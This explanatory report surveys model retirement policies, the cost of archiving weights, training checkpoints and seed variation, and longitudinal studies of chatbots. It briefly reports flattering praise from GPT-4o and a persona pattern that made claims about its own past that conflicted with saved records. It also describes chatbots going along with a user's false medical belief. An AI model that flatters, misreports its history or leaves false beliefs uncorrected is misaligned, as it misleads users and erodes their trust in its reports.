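Other companies offer less in their retirement policies. OpenAI's policy does not mention preserving weights. It says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, though they have to contact the sales team for terms. Google says retired models on its cloud platform are permanently deactivated, but does not say what happens to the weights. It may let some customers pay to keep using a model longer. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, another forum post, cites a notice from Google that Gemini 2.5 Flash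 would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026.

### What continued access would cost

Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in line with their number. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for a service that answers at any hour. A simple version of the cost is

total cost = N × F + R × V

where N is the number of models, F is the cost of keeping one model loaded and ready, R is the number of requests and V is the cost of answering one. An old model gets few requests, so R hardly changes when the provider keeps it. But F remains, because the weights have to occupy the memory of expensive chips even while nobody is using them.

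In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 models that still accepted requests and 20 that it had retired. If every model cost the same to serve, bringing back all 20 would more than double the total cost.

However, research rarely needs a model at every hour. Suppose Anthropic loaded each retired model for one week per quarter. Thirteen models could then take turns on the machines that one model occupies all year, and two sets of machines would cover all 20. The cost would rise by about 11%, or two models' worth on top of 18. According to its release notes, Google already offers a half-price service for requests that can wait, which it runs at quiet times and aims to finish within 24 hours.

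This estimate covers only machines. Engineers would also have to keep old models working as chips, software and safety filters change, and that work grows with the number of models even if each runs for only four weeks a year. Companies also have limited capacity, which Google gave as its reason for closing the Gemini 2.5 models to new users. Occasional access would cost much less than permanent access, but only the companies know whether the cost would be low.

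### What a research archive would need

Anthropic's arrangement for Opus 3 is the closest thing to a research archive of a closed model. A fuller version could make every retired model available on a published schedule, such as the one week per quarter described above, and let researchers submit their test batteries in advance. The terms of use would have to permit benchmarking. Requests outside the scheduled weeks should return an error, never an answer from another model.

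The archive should preserve each model's weights along with the software that ran it, its numerical precision, its default settings and any system prompt.

Researchers would also need evidence that a revived model behaves as it did before. In the model's last weeks of service, the provider could collect several thousand of its answers to a public set of prompts and publish them. Years later, anyone could run the same prompts on the revived model and compare the two samples with a method such as Model Equality Testing. Without the earlier sample, researchers could not rule out that a difference between old and new results came from the new system running the model.

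Someone other than the developer might hold a second copy of the weights, since Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company. A national library or public research institute could keep the copy sealed and open it only under agreed conditions. Companies would have good reasons to hesitate, because weights are valuable to competitors and a thief could run them without safety filters. Publishing the weights of old models would remove the need for an archive, but it would permanently allow anyone to run them without those filters.

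Until such archives exist, outside researchers can be sure of keeping only a closed model's answers. Sarkar recommends treating every raw output as the main product of a study and dating each measurement, so that readers understand a ranking as a record of one period.

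## Why is change during training so seldom traced?

A language model changes most before its release, but its finished weights hold little record of how training produced them. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of the models it retires therefore saves little of this history. A model starts with random weights that produce gibberish. Over hundreds of thousands of small adjustments, called steps, it learns grammar, facts and arithmetic, along with unintended biases. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, mainly so that they can resume a run after a fault. Outsiders seldom see these checkpoints, and even less often get a second run to compare with the first.

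### When, in what order and how fast

The usual record of training is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It tends to fall smoothly, but it is an average over every kind of text, so it doesn't show what the model is learning at any moment. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes a study that tracked this learning by comparing small language models with much simpler programs that only count words and short word sequences. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies. Later they were closest to counts of word pairs, and then to counts of three, four and five words in a row.

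Trott, a cognitive scientist, also studied how models learn to distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. The "lamb" in "marinated lamb" is closer in meaning to the one in "roasted lamb" than to the one in "friendly lamb". Every model he and a colleague tested began to reflect this at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In the smallest model, certain attention heads (components that link one word to another) began to connect "lamb" to "marinated" at the same time. Disabling those heads had no effect at early checkpoints, before the model had learned the task, but hurt its performance at later ones. Either the timing or the disabling alone would be weak evidence that the heads mattered, but together they make a reasonable case, at least for small models. In larger models, other heads did some of the same work, so disabling a few had less effect.

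Checkpoints can also show when unwanted tendencies appear. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that small models began to learn grammatical gender agreement between training steps 100 and 1,000, and that a strong preference for male words appeared at about the same time. Testing only the finished models would have revealed the preference but not when it appeared. The researchers caution that their bias benchmarks are small and unreliable.

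The most systematic study of the order in which language models learn skills is *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026). They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten open models and noted when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multistep problems mostly came last. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs.

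The second prediction, that a chained task appears no earlier than its parts, held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the chained task appeared before one of its parts, and in three before both. This suggests that models do not always learn a skill from the parts a researcher has in mind.

The agreement between models also depends on how learning a task is defined. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. If the threshold is half the best score, a model that never exceeds 10% accuracy counts as having learned the task at 5%, which is little evidence of learning.

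Whether a change looks sudden depends on the gaps between checkpoints. Twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens are 50 billion tokens apart, so Trott's change at 2 billion tokens would be over by the first one. A researcher would see that the ability was absent at the start and present at the first checkpoint, but could not tell whether it took a hundred steps or ten thousand to develop.

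### Checkpoints are cheap to keep

The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi has released one of the largest open training records. Its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes six models with a total of 380 checkpoints. The largest model's final weights take up 758 gigabytes, so if all 68 of its checkpoints were that size, they would take up about 52 terabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $1,000 a month, which is trivial compared with the cost of training the model.

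Most developers release none of this. Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes open models, notes that researchers often get only the final weights. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares a model with human brain scans at several points in training. The study uses Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 because, as far as the researchers knew, it was the best open-weight model under 10 billion parameters that came with enough checkpoints.

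A company that sells access to a closed model has the same reasons to guard its checkpoints as its final weights, and an early checkpoint may also lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. These reasons are much weaker for developers who already release both their final weights and the base model. Even a closed developer could run an outside researcher's tests on its own checkpoints and publish the scores, which would reveal far less than releasing the weights.

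A released series of checkpoints can still leave out part of the training history. While training the K2-Horizon models, the team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps for the long term. When the loss jumped, they sometimes went back to an earlier checkpoint and discarded the steps since. They did this 40 times while pre-training the largest model. In the first phase of that run, 69% of the jumps happened in steps the team discarded, so anyone who studied only the remaining steps would think the training had been much more stable than it was.

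Conditions other than the amount of training can also change during a run. After 210,000 steps, the team gave the largest model a new mixture of text, so a new ability just after that point could be due to the new text. They later averaged the weights of four checkpoints and continued training from the result, which no single step had produced.

### What a second run costs

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the text. To learn whether a result depends on those choices, somebody has to train the model again with another seed, and the second run costs as much as the first. A standard approximation for the computing involved is

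operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this comes to 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. Suppose that each GPU, the type of chip most developers use for training, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The run then takes 2.1 × 10⁸ seconds of GPU time, or about 58,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $117,000. The table applies the same assumptions to other runs:

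| Run | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | One run | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest PolyPythias model | 410 million | 300 billion | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Worked example | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | $117,000 | $1.17 million |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | $30 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | – | – | 10²⁶ | $139 million | $1.4 billion |

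The K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to train. The last row gives the threshold above which SB 53, California's frontier AI law, applies. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how they train their models. Outsiders therefore cannot fill in that row for a particular closed model from published figures.

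The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained a model with 774 million parameters on 26.5 billion tokens from old books. The formula gives 85 GPU-hours, but their run took 720 on older chips and would have cost $1,440 at commercial rates. Newer chips can be faster than the formula assumes. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that training a 2.7-billion-parameter model takes about a week on 128 recent GPUs, or 21,500 GPU-hours. By the formula, that run needed nearly as many operations as the worked example, so the chips were more than twice as fast as assumed, though they probably also cost more than $2 an hour to rent.

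The estimates exclude salaries, failed runs and the experiments that precede a large run, but a repeat would need less of all three. A large laboratory could also afford ten short runs. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier team that trained Llama-2-7B from ten different seeds on 210 billion tokens each. On the assumptions above, the ten runs would cost about $122,000 in total. That team saved 21 intermediate checkpoints but did not release them.

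### The open records

Modern work on training dynamics owes much to Pythia, a set of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. It now covers ten sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run. Twelve fall within the first 1,000 steps, when models change a lot, and the rest come every 1,000 steps. To make PolyPythias, Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs with new random seeds at each of five small sizes.

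| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Seeds per size | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Ten, from 14 million to 12 billion | 1 | 154 per run |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Five, from 14 million to 410 million | 10 | 154 per run |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 billion and 32 billion | 1 | From every stage |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | Six, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion | 1 | 380 in all |
| Olmicro (2026) | Five, from 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1 | 1,707 in all |

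Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia, whose largest model scores no better than chance on the knowledge test MMLU. Training the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, so a university group could repeat the run with ten seeds in under two weeks.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes checkpoints for every stage of development, including those after pre-training. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does the same for a model with 16 billion parameters. But every recent family in the table has only one finished model per size. The only family with many seeds stops at 410 million parameters, and van der Wal and colleagues attribute this limit to computing costs.

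Open records also depend on a few funders. According to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA awarded Ai2 $152 million in August 2025 to build open models for science.

Even public checkpoints need careful labelling, because a repository's default version can change, much as an alias can. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used the default versions of several Olmo models and recorded the code that identifies each exact version, so that others can fetch the same files.

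### What changes when only the seed changes

The ten PolyPythias runs at each model size use the same code, settings and collection of text. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the software shuffles and packs the text, so the main comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

In most ways the runs were very alike. At a given size, their accuracy rose at about the same steps and ended at about the same level. However, they often got different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

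κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The new seeds ended at a kappa of about 0.5 with the original run. On questions with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs gave the same answer about 62% of the time.

This matters for comparing releases, because if a company retrained a small model from scratch with the same recipe and a new seed, many of its individual answers would change without anyone having intended it. Kaplan's null test doesn't include this variation because it compares two samples from the same weights. A null test for claims about training would have to compare two training runs.

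Two of the 50 runs failed, with jumps in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Both were of models with 410 million parameters. Someone who had done only two of the ten runs at that size, chosen at random, would have had a 62% chance of missing both failures. Someone who had done only one run, and got one of the failures, might have concluded that the recipe does not work at that size.

The researchers looked for early signs of failure by sorting checkpoints into five states according to statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. The eight healthy runs at that size passed through the states in order. The two failed runs entered one state too early and later fell back, and their paths diverged from the healthy ones long before their accuracy did. The method does not yet work as an early warning, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's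 final accuracy reliably, and by then most of the training budget has been spent.

Models trained from different random seeds can also have the same ability but carry it out differently. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites Rivière and Trott's finding that the layers containing the attention heads most responsible for telling apart the meanings of ambiguous words vary from seed to seed. A claim that a particular layer handles ambiguous words may therefore be true of only one run. The point in training at which the ability appears is more likely to be similar across runs.

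Repeating an experiment can reveal real effects as well as weed out false ones. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested combinations of five design changes in a small model and repeated each combination with a second seed. The repeats revealed benefits that a first statistical estimate had treated as noise. Two seeds are few, but a single seed gives no direct measure of how much results vary.

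### Changes after pre-training

After pre-training, developers usually train a model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They then train it to give better answers, using either pairs of good and bad answers or rewards for successful attempts. If they release a checkpoint after each stage, researchers can tell which stage caused a change.

*Coopshift* (2026) uses this design to study cooperation. It compares three checkpoints from each of seven model lineages, taken before fine-tuning, after training on example answers, and after the preference or reward stage. The study reports that post-training amplifies the "memory curse", in which a longer memory of past interactions makes models less cooperative. Seven lineages provide stronger evidence than one, but the final stage used different methods in different lineages, and a single checkpoint per stage cannot show whether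 the change came early or late in that stage.

The study also shows how easily a researcher can pick the wrong starting point. InternLM2, one of the lineages, has two public 7-billion-parameter versions from before fine-tuning. One had extra pre-training, and the fine-tuned model descends from the other. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the wrong version would have mixed the effects of the extra pre-training with those of fine-tuning.

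A model can also keep changing for a long time within one stage of training. In December 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 Think, which had gone through 21 more days of reinforcement learning (training by reward) than its predecessor. Data Phoenix reports that its score rose by more than 5 points on competition mathematics and by more than 20 on a test of following instructions. A researcher who treated the earlier release as the end point of that training would have badly underestimated its effect on instruction-following. The extra training used 224 GPUs and took about 113,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as the whole pre-training run in the worked example, so repeating this stage with other seeds can also take a lot of compute.

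The K2-Horizon team found that the same training can affect large and small models differently. Long training on extended tasks made the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the team added a short training stage to correct this. In the 0.9-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics made the answers lose their variety. Alternating mathematics with programming prevented this.

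### Saphra's case for studying development

Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute when she spoke to Quanta, has argued for years that people who want to explain language models should study how they develop. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts a famous line about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the basic method of adjusting a model's weights during training.

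Saphra's argument is partly about avoiding false explanations. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. When other researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the networks performed better, but someone who looked only at the finished network might well assume that it needs them. Saphra compares such features to vestigial organs, which an animal inherits but no longer needs.

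She also sees differences between seeds as a research tool. If an internal structure and a behaviour appear together across many runs that differ only in their seed, they are probably linked. Researchers cannot make that comparison with only one finished model. She says that companies that give researchers some access to a model's internals rarely include checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer.

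Saphra also co-wrote the position paper by Biderman and colleagues, which sets out what such a science should eventually allow. Researchers would first predict a model's properties before training ends, then intervene when a run is heading towards a bad result, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties they want. The paper's best example of progress is memorisation. The team behind Pythia predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Their first experiments found that the order of the training text made no difference, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

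Some people who work on safety think companies should concentrate on fixing harmful behaviour after training, because they are releasing models now and a theory of training may take decades. Biderman and colleagues reply that such fixes are often necessary, but that relying on them leads to recurring failures, such as prompts that get around a model's refusals. That is plausible, though nobody has shown that knowledge of training dynamics would have prevented those failures in a large commercial model. Others think experiments and benchmarks are enough as long as models keep improving. Biderman and colleagues answer that success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next.

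Most of the evidence on how models change during training comes from small open models, while most people use large, closed ones. This is a weakness of the research, because the large models also differ in their data and later training, and may develop in ways that small ones do not.

### How far small models predict large ones

How well smaller models predict larger ones depends on what a researcher wants to predict, but overall measures carry over well. A trend line through the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score of 56.5 to within 0.3 points. Four of the K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves were almost the same once the team had scaled them to end at the same level.

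Yet two of those four, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the same text in the same order and still behaved differently during training. The smaller model's loss jumped 403 times on the path that led to the final model, compared with 100 times for the larger one.

The order in which skills appear also carries over only partly from one model to another. In Liu and colleagues' results, the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 correlated more strongly with a Pythia model of similar size (0.92) than with the 13-billion-parameter model from its own family (0.72). The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the smallest model and the largest Olmo 2. Size seems to have mattered more than family, so the findings may not hold for models many times larger than any in the study. The tasks were also simple enough for small models to learn, so the results don't show when a model learns to plan a long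 project or recognise that it is being tested.

Some patterns in the smallest models disappear as size increases. The four smaller PolyPythias sizes temporarily lost accuracy midway through training, but the largest did not. Trott found that larger models converge earlier and vary less between runs with different seeds. If this continues at much larger sizes, a single run of a large model may be more representative than a single run of a small one, which would make the lack of repeat runs less damaging. The available models with multiple seeds are too small to test this.

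For some questions about a large model, the best evidence comes from its own earlier checkpoints. In research cited by Biderman and colleagues, these were better than fully trained smaller models at predicting which passages the large model would memorise by the end of training. For a closed model, only the developer has those checkpoints.

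## What can long engagement by people add to repeated tests?

Outsiders can rarely get a closed model's checkpoints or log probabilities, but anyone can use the model for months and keep notes. Some researchers treat this as a method, which they borrow from anthropology. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) explains that anthropologists doing fieldwork live in a community for one to three years, join in its daily life and write down what they see. They aim for a "thick description", which includes what an act means to the people involved. A thin description of a wink includes only the muscle contraction, so readers cannot tell the wink from a twitch.

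Fieldwork with a language model consists of a long period of ordinary use. The researcher uses the model for real work, saves the conversations, notes anything odd and checks earlier exchanges to see whether it is new. In many such studies, the researchers observe themselves as well as the model. According to *When the Loop Closes* (2026), this gives them a view of the process that no outside observer could have, but it also makes them depend on self-reports that their own involvement may distort.

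### What sustained use can notice

In *Musical Mirrors* (2026), Xiao describes using ChatGPT as a sounding board for songwriting from July 2025 to May 2026, in three long threads with 5,966 messages. Xiao wrote the words and music and asked the model only to respond to them. One song, based on the Latin Requiem, came up in all three threads, so it served as a rough fixed prompt. GPT-4o called the cycle of songs "devastatingly beautiful". GPT-5.2 discussed how Fauré, Britten and Pärt had cut or rearranged traditional texts. In the last thread, which ran from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, replies tended to end with one-line summaries. Few people would have thought to test for this beforehand, but someone who had read the threads could now write a question about it.

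Other habits appear only in long conversations. Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God* describes how conversations between Claude models drift towards consciousness and then spiritual themes. One interviewee calls this the default outcome, especially for Opus models, unless the prompt steers the conversation elsewhere. A feedback loop may explain the drift, with each copy reflecting and strengthening a slight inclination in the other. Such a loop could not develop in a test made up of single questions.

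The 20-turn conversations that Kirgis and colleagues simulated come closer, but are still short compared with months of use. Laboratory studies with real people are often short too. Participants in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) each chatted for 20 minutes in total. The researchers acknowledge that the riskiest drift, in companionship and emotional support, develops over many sessions and days.

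Some faults develop over so many turns of conversation that they are hard to reproduce in a test. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) starts from two failures that came up in conversation and that the researchers saved word for word. In 40 scripted sessions, they showed one to models from ten families and checked whether each model spotted the problem. They judged the other impractical to reproduce with their test because it had built up over many turns of a long session.

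### Synthetic ethnography

Three social scientists, de Seta, Pohjonen and Knuutila, have turned this kind of engagement into a named method. Their *Synthetic ethnography* (2025) summarises their 2024 journal article, which argues that researchers can use generative models as instruments for studying how the models work, as well as watch people build and use them. In a forerunner, *Latent space ethnography* (2022), they asked models to picture key historical events.

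They call their techniques field devices. The article presents three, each with an example from one author's research:

| Field device | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory content creation | Makes synthetic media alongside the people who make it | A study of deepfakes |
| Trace archives | Treats the model as a record of its training data and looks for traces of them | How a text-to-image model's training data represent ethnicity |
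| Latent space walks | Moves step by step through the numerical space in which the model represents what it has learned | An interactive tool for such walks |

De Seta used another method in *Synthetic Probes* (2024). Over six months, he generated more than 1,000 four-second clips of China with ModelScopeT2V, a text-to-video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He used more than 80 short prompts, drawing on the results of one to choose the next, and moved on when further clips showed nothing new. "Chinese man" produced distant, featureless figures on grey pavements, while "man, China" produced colourful close-ups. Every clip had an imitation watermark from Shutterstock, whose stock footage was part of the training data.

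De Seta designed his probes by interacting with one particular model, so he stresses that they are not benchmark tasks to run across models. Improvising prompts this way helps with discovery but makes comparison over time harder. If the prompts in month six differ from those in month one, different results are weak evidence that the model changed. A researcher who wants both discovery and comparison can keep improvising but repeat a few of the early prompts throughout.

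He starts from the problem that users often see neither the model nor its training data, so they have to infer what they can from inputs and outputs. His work is less useful for studying models that change. He suggests that probes can compare outputs from different times, and that a fixed seed (the number that sets the random choices in generating a clip) makes a probe repeatable. He treats generative models as deterministic, which is reasonable for a saved copy run under fixed conditions. A hosted language model isn't guaranteed to be deterministic, so a repeated probe of one needs a null test, just as a battery does.

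### Twelve hundred journal entries

*Reading the Grain*, a series in a newsletter on "machine ethology", applies open-ended engagement to successive releases. It began when the writer gave a model an empty notebook, told it the notebook was its own, and watched it fill 67 entries. The larger study compares Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8:

1. The software sends the model a system prompt containing its earlier entries in that notebook.
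2. A short message tells the model that it has no task and may stay silent.
3. The model writes an entry at a temperature of 1.0, and the software adds it to the notebook.
4. After 20 entries, the software starts a new, empty notebook.

The four models had 15 notebooks each, with 20 entries per notebook, for a total of 1,200 entries. The writer counted phrases and topics, turned entries into embeddings to compare their meaning, and trained classifiers to tell them apart.

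All four models hedged less as their notebooks filled. The drop in distancing language ranged from 20% for Opus 4.6 to 57% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 referred to its own past in the first person 3.62 times per entry. Opus 4.8 did so 0.33 times per entry, and more often called the writer of its earlier entries "he".

The models also differed in how they kept a tone, which a set of separate questions could not have shown. Opus 4.8's tone carried over from one entry to the next about twice as strongly as Opus 4.6's. But a classifier identified which of a model's 15 notebooks an entry came from 77% of the time for Opus 4.5, 58% for Opus 4.8 and 46% for Opus 4.6, compared with about 7% by chance. The writer concludes that Opus 4.5 keeps the voice a notebook starts with, while Opus 4.8 follows the latest entry and gradually drifts.

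The writer then tried to break the findings, and several shrank:

| First result | After a check |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 leads on 13 of 15 topics | It leads on 5 after a strict control for length |
| A classifier names the model behind an entry 89% of the time | 65% without the first 50 words or any clues from length |
| A ranking of the models by how widely their entries range in meaning | The order reverses under another reasonable analysis |

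The topic result did not hold up because Opus 4.6 averaged 2,000 words per entry and Opus 4.5 only 360. An entry counted as covering a topic if one sentence matched, so long entries counted as covering nearly every topic. The writer also recorded predictions before generating the last five notebooks for each model, and most were correct. Many informal studies neither check for effects like entry length nor record predictions in advance.

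The post's measurements still have problems. It counts first-person memories per entry, not per word. If Opus 4.8's entries were as short as Opus 4.5's, the elevenfold gap would be only about twofold per word. Another measure, which rises for Opus 4.7, is meant to count words with which a model belittles itself, such as "small", but the examples include "a small moth", which is not about the model. The post also attributes ten points of the classifier's lost accuracy to opening habits and eight to length, but its figures give 18 and 6.

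The explanation is weaker than the measurements. The writer proposes that training fit the underlying character of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but worked against that of 4.7 and 4.8. By the writer's own account, though, training that fits a model's character leaves no trace, and a character that training had flattened completely would look the same, so the notebooks can't test the idea.

The study also doesn't follow any model through time in the usual sense. The software could have produced 20 entries in an afternoon with the same weights throughout, so the change within a notebook comes from the earlier text that accumulates in it. Researchers could test how much of a voice comes from the weights by having Opus 4.8 continue a notebook that Opus 4.5 began.

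### Why both sides have to be separated

People who use a chatbot for months change along with its text, a factor that was absent from the journal study. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists some of these changes: early excitement wears off, people learn how the tool behaves, and they adapt it to new purposes. Xiao kept telling ChatGPT to stop proposing lyrics, to justify its praise and to save its warnings for the end. Its replies became more grounded over the months, but each thread also spanned at least three models. Xiao concludes that the effects of new models and new habits cannot be separated in this case.

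Earlier text can also make a model seem more perceptive than it is. After Xiao described a "prismatic quality" in the songwriter's voice, Claude soon began to use and endorse the phrase. Stored memory extends this effect across conversations. When a user asks the same question in March and June, the model may receive two different prompts, because the service has added facts about the user to the second.

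A model's own account of its past is not a reliable record. In *Relational Structure in Motion* (2026), Kihara analyses a single long relationship with AI systems, using records from 2025 and 2026. Kihara came to recognise several persona-like patterns of response. Responses in one of these patterns began to describe earlier events as part of the persona's own history and to make broad claims that conflicted with the saved records.

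A controlled study by Google DeepMind shows how much can change on the human side alone. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control version remembered nothing from one day to the next, the memory version received summaries of earlier conversations, and the survey version received a profile based on a questionnaire. The table shows how participants' ratings changed, in points on the rating scale:

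| Rating | Rise per session | Extra rise with memory | Extra rise with survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Usefulness | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

None of the extra rises was statistically significant. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth, even in the control group, whose chatbot started each day with no memory of earlier sessions. Some people in that group might well have written that the model was growing warmer if they had kept a diary.

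Akbulut and colleagues attribute these rises to repeated exposure. But the topic changed daily and no group filled in the questionnaires without chatting, so a more engaging topic or practice with the questions could account for part of the rises. The comparison between versions is stronger, since all three groups had the same schedule.

Personalisation did have some effects. Counts from the transcripts suggest that the rate at which people disclosed personal information rose faster with the memory version, although their own ratings of how much they disclosed did not differ. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice, even though the memory version had no earlier session to draw on. The researchers suggest that its system prompt, which already contained instructions on personalising, may explain the difference.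 Comparing a service with memory on and off could similarly measure the effect of the instructions that come with the feature.

### The dispute over such evidence

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) object to treating a model as a human-like psychological subject. They argue that psychologists developed their scales for people and that a model's text only superficially resembles human behaviour. They would rather treat the model as an intervention and measure its effects on users. Thick description faces a related difficulty because it depends on what someone meant by an act such as a wink, and researchers disagree about whether a model means anything. *Reading the Grain* warns that writing about an experience is not the same as having one, but it also describes a model's modest phrasing as a "defensive" crouch, a reading one of the models had offered in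 its notebook.

This objection counts against explanations that appeal to a model's feelings, but not against many of the observations. For example, anyone with the transcripts can check that GPT-5.2 discussed composers where GPT-4o gave praise. Kihara also doesn't claim that the personas are conscious or exist as separate entities inside a model.

Selective reporting is harder to deal with. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) catalogues public comments on models' writing habits and notes what each one lacks. A complaint about GPT-6 Astra's dense prose came without the complete prompt or output, so other people could not test it. A report on earlier Claude models mixed different effort settings, but others could test it because it included prompts, examples and links for reproducing the problem. Researchers who study their own use also choose which episodes to report, and Kihara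 did not code the whole archive uniformly.

Researchers who keep full transcripts can check their own descriptions against them. Kihara had described one persona as a consistently reliable observer, but withdrew the description after the archive showed that the persona had claimed more than the evidence supported. In *The interpreter as developer* (2026), a conference interpreter built a tool with a language model and was also its user and researcher. As safeguards, the interpreter kept timestamped logs, followed a rule to keep the failures, and made only narrow claims. Kihara concedes that such measures do not replace independent coders. Kihara, Xiao and the interpreter each worked alone. If several people had described the same transcripts separately, their disagreements would have shown how much of a description depends on the observer.

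Testing a model from a fresh account helps to separate its behavior from the effects of its history with one user. Xiao did something similar by showing finished songs to Claude and Gemini with no earlier conversation, and Gemini found signs of a betrayal in a past life. But Claude and Gemini are made by different companies from ChatGPT, so the history was not the only thing that changed. Showing the same songs to the same model through a new ChatGPT account would have been a better comparison.

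The most convincing way to confirm a habit that someone has noticed in a model is to test for it afterwards, as Anthropic could do once Claude Code users had sent it reproducible examples. The test needs new conversations, because the ones that suggested the habit are bound to contain it. A negative result doesn't always rule the habit out, since a short test may not recreate what built up over weeks of conversation. In that case, the original transcript still shows that the model behaved that way once, but not how often it does so.

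## How can a study be designed to survive these limits?

Suppose a small team notices that chatbots sometimes fail to correct a user's false belief. For example, someone who thinks antibiotics cure flu asks how many days to take them, and the chatbot just gives a number. The team wants to know whether three hosted models, A, B and C, become more or less likely to do this over a year. It measures the correction rate, the share of replies that point out the mistake.

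Every month for twelve months, the team sends each model 200 such questions, five times each. It sends the same questions to a control, a small open-weight model that it stores and runs itself. The team also automatically checks each endpoint for changes every hour. The three hosted models come from different companies, so a fault at one is unlikely to affect the others. For each, the team requests a fixed snapshot through the company's own API and picks a recent release, which will probably stay available longest. The results will therefore describe what developers get, which may differ from what people see in the apps.

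### Frozen questions and fresh ones

Of the 200 questions asked each month, 160 stay the same all year and 40 are new. The team writes all 640 questions before the first wave, a quarter each on health, law, history and personal finance. It then randomly chooses within each subject which questions to repeat and when to use the others, so the repeated and new sets are equally hard on average.

Frozen questions make the waves comparable only if everything around them also stays the same. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, recorded a large fall in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds. As Rothman reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), investigators concluded that the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change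 the measure." The team therefore gives each question its own conversation, with the same system prompt and formatting every month.

Frozen questions can also enter a model's training data, so Parikh, who publishes his batteries, recommends using fresh scenes alongside the frozen ones. The team keeps its questions private until the study ends, but the provider still receives a copy with every request.

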